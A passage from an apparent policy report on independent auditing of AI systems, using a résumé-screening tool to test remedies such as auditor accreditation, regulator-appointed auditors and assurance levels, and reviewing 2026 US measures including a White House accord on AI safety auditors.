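*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health. It found that their designs vary widely, and concluded that requiring audits is unlikely to make anyone accountable for AI without the right surrounding institutions. The table applies the main proposals to the résumé tool.

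| Remedy | What it could prevent | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited auditors | The employer's own staff call themselves independent | A competent auditor accepts a narrow scope |
| Published standards | An auditor picks favourable records | The provider looks for the most lenient auditor who meets the standard |
| Auditors chosen by a regulator | The provider picks a lenient auditor | The provider holds back data |
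| Protection for outside researchers | The provider keeps office jobs out of every test | The researchers can't see real applicants' records |
| Liability for false reports | An auditor signs a ratio without checking it | An auditor signs a true but unhelpful finding |
| Stated levels of assurance | A buyer mistakes a review of documents for a test | The provider buys the lowest level |

Auditors can't be accredited without standards to assess them against. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying audit methods and accrediting whole firms. It preferred to start with professionals because the standards needed for the other two were not mature enough. It also planned a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.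 Starting with professionals seems reasonable, but a voluntary code can't stop a firm that ignores it from selling audits.

Brundage and colleagues, who write about the most advanced developers, go further. They propose several tiers of accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI. These organisations could gain business from the proposal, but its rules on disclosure and shopping around would also restrict them.

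Published standards can cover independence as well as methods. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of the largest online platforms, bars auditors from taking a fee that depends on the result or auditing a platform to which they sold other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months. It also limits how many years in a row one firm can do the audits. A hiring law could copy these rules almost word for word. It could also require auditors to use every application from a stated period, so that nobody could choose which ones to include.

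A regulator can choose the auditor and make the company pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already has this power over financial firms, through what it calls skilled person reviews. In a variation on this arrangement, Upstart paid for its lending monitor, but two organisations speaking for borrowers had to agree to the appointment. But a regulator needs staff who can tell a good auditor from a bad one, and the New York department that enforces the hiring law made little use of the technical help available to it.

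Outside researchers don't depend on a client, but they may break a website's terms of service when they create fictitious applicants. Two of the Northeastern auditors of pymetrics, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, had earlier sued the US government because they feared prosecution for testing hiring websites this way. In 2020 a federal judge concluded that merely breaking such terms was not a crime under the main federal hacking law. A company can still close researchers' accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 with a New York University team studying political advertising. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for good-faith researchers and auditors who follow good practice. Such protection would be an inexpensive way to have the résumé tool tested for office jobs without the provider's permission.

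Liability works best when a report is specific. A court could establish that an auditor who reported a ratio of 0.88 had counted 66 women twice, but it would struggle to decide whether a tool was "free of bias". Auditors who fear lawsuits might therefore write more precise reports, which would help readers. They might also limit themselves to very narrow findings, refuse risky clients and pass on the cost of insurance, making audits harder for small providers to afford.

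Accountants distinguish between "reasonable" assurance, for which they state a conclusion, and "limited" assurance, for which they do less work and report only that they noticed nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and looks at the whole company. The top level would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the two highest levels is feasible yet. If Brundage and colleagues are right, no auditor can yet promise to detect a determined attempt at deception by one of the most advanced AI developers.

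A label of this kind would be useful for ordinary business tools if its criteria suited them. For the résumé tool, the lowest level might mean that the auditor checked the provider's own calculations, and the next might mean that the auditor drew the sample from the employer's records. Unlike a ban on client-paid audits, a label would need no new agency or source of money. It would not make a weak audit stronger, so buyers who needed more assurance would have to refuse the lowest level.

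### Independent assessment in US policy

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text sets out four layers of oversight that companies should have for the most advanced models: internal controls, a team that checks them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

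Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

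*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no settled standards to audit against for the first month. The companies will write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

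The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, and independent review of assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if buyers came to expect accreditation. The criticism still seems right, because under the accord an evaluator who helped design a company's controls could apparently also assess them.

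The accord's controls concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. If the employer's résumé tool runs on a signatory's model, a favourable report from that company's new auditor will therefore be no evidence of how the tool ranks women.

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. Groves and colleagues note that Colorado's rules against algorithmic bias in insurance don't require independent audits either. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on independent verification, but no such federal requirement had become law by early December.

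The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, its analysis of these efforts, two weeks before the accord. The proposals it covers include audits of particular uses, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors working inside AI companies. Some proposals would create a market of "independent verification organizations" to certify models. CDT warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

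This could happen if the law rewarded companies for passing an audit. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would in its original form have given developers certified by a private body a defence against some injury claims. If a hiring law worked like that, a provider could choose a lenient auditor, exclude office jobs from the audit, and then use the certificate in court against an applicant who had no say in either decision.
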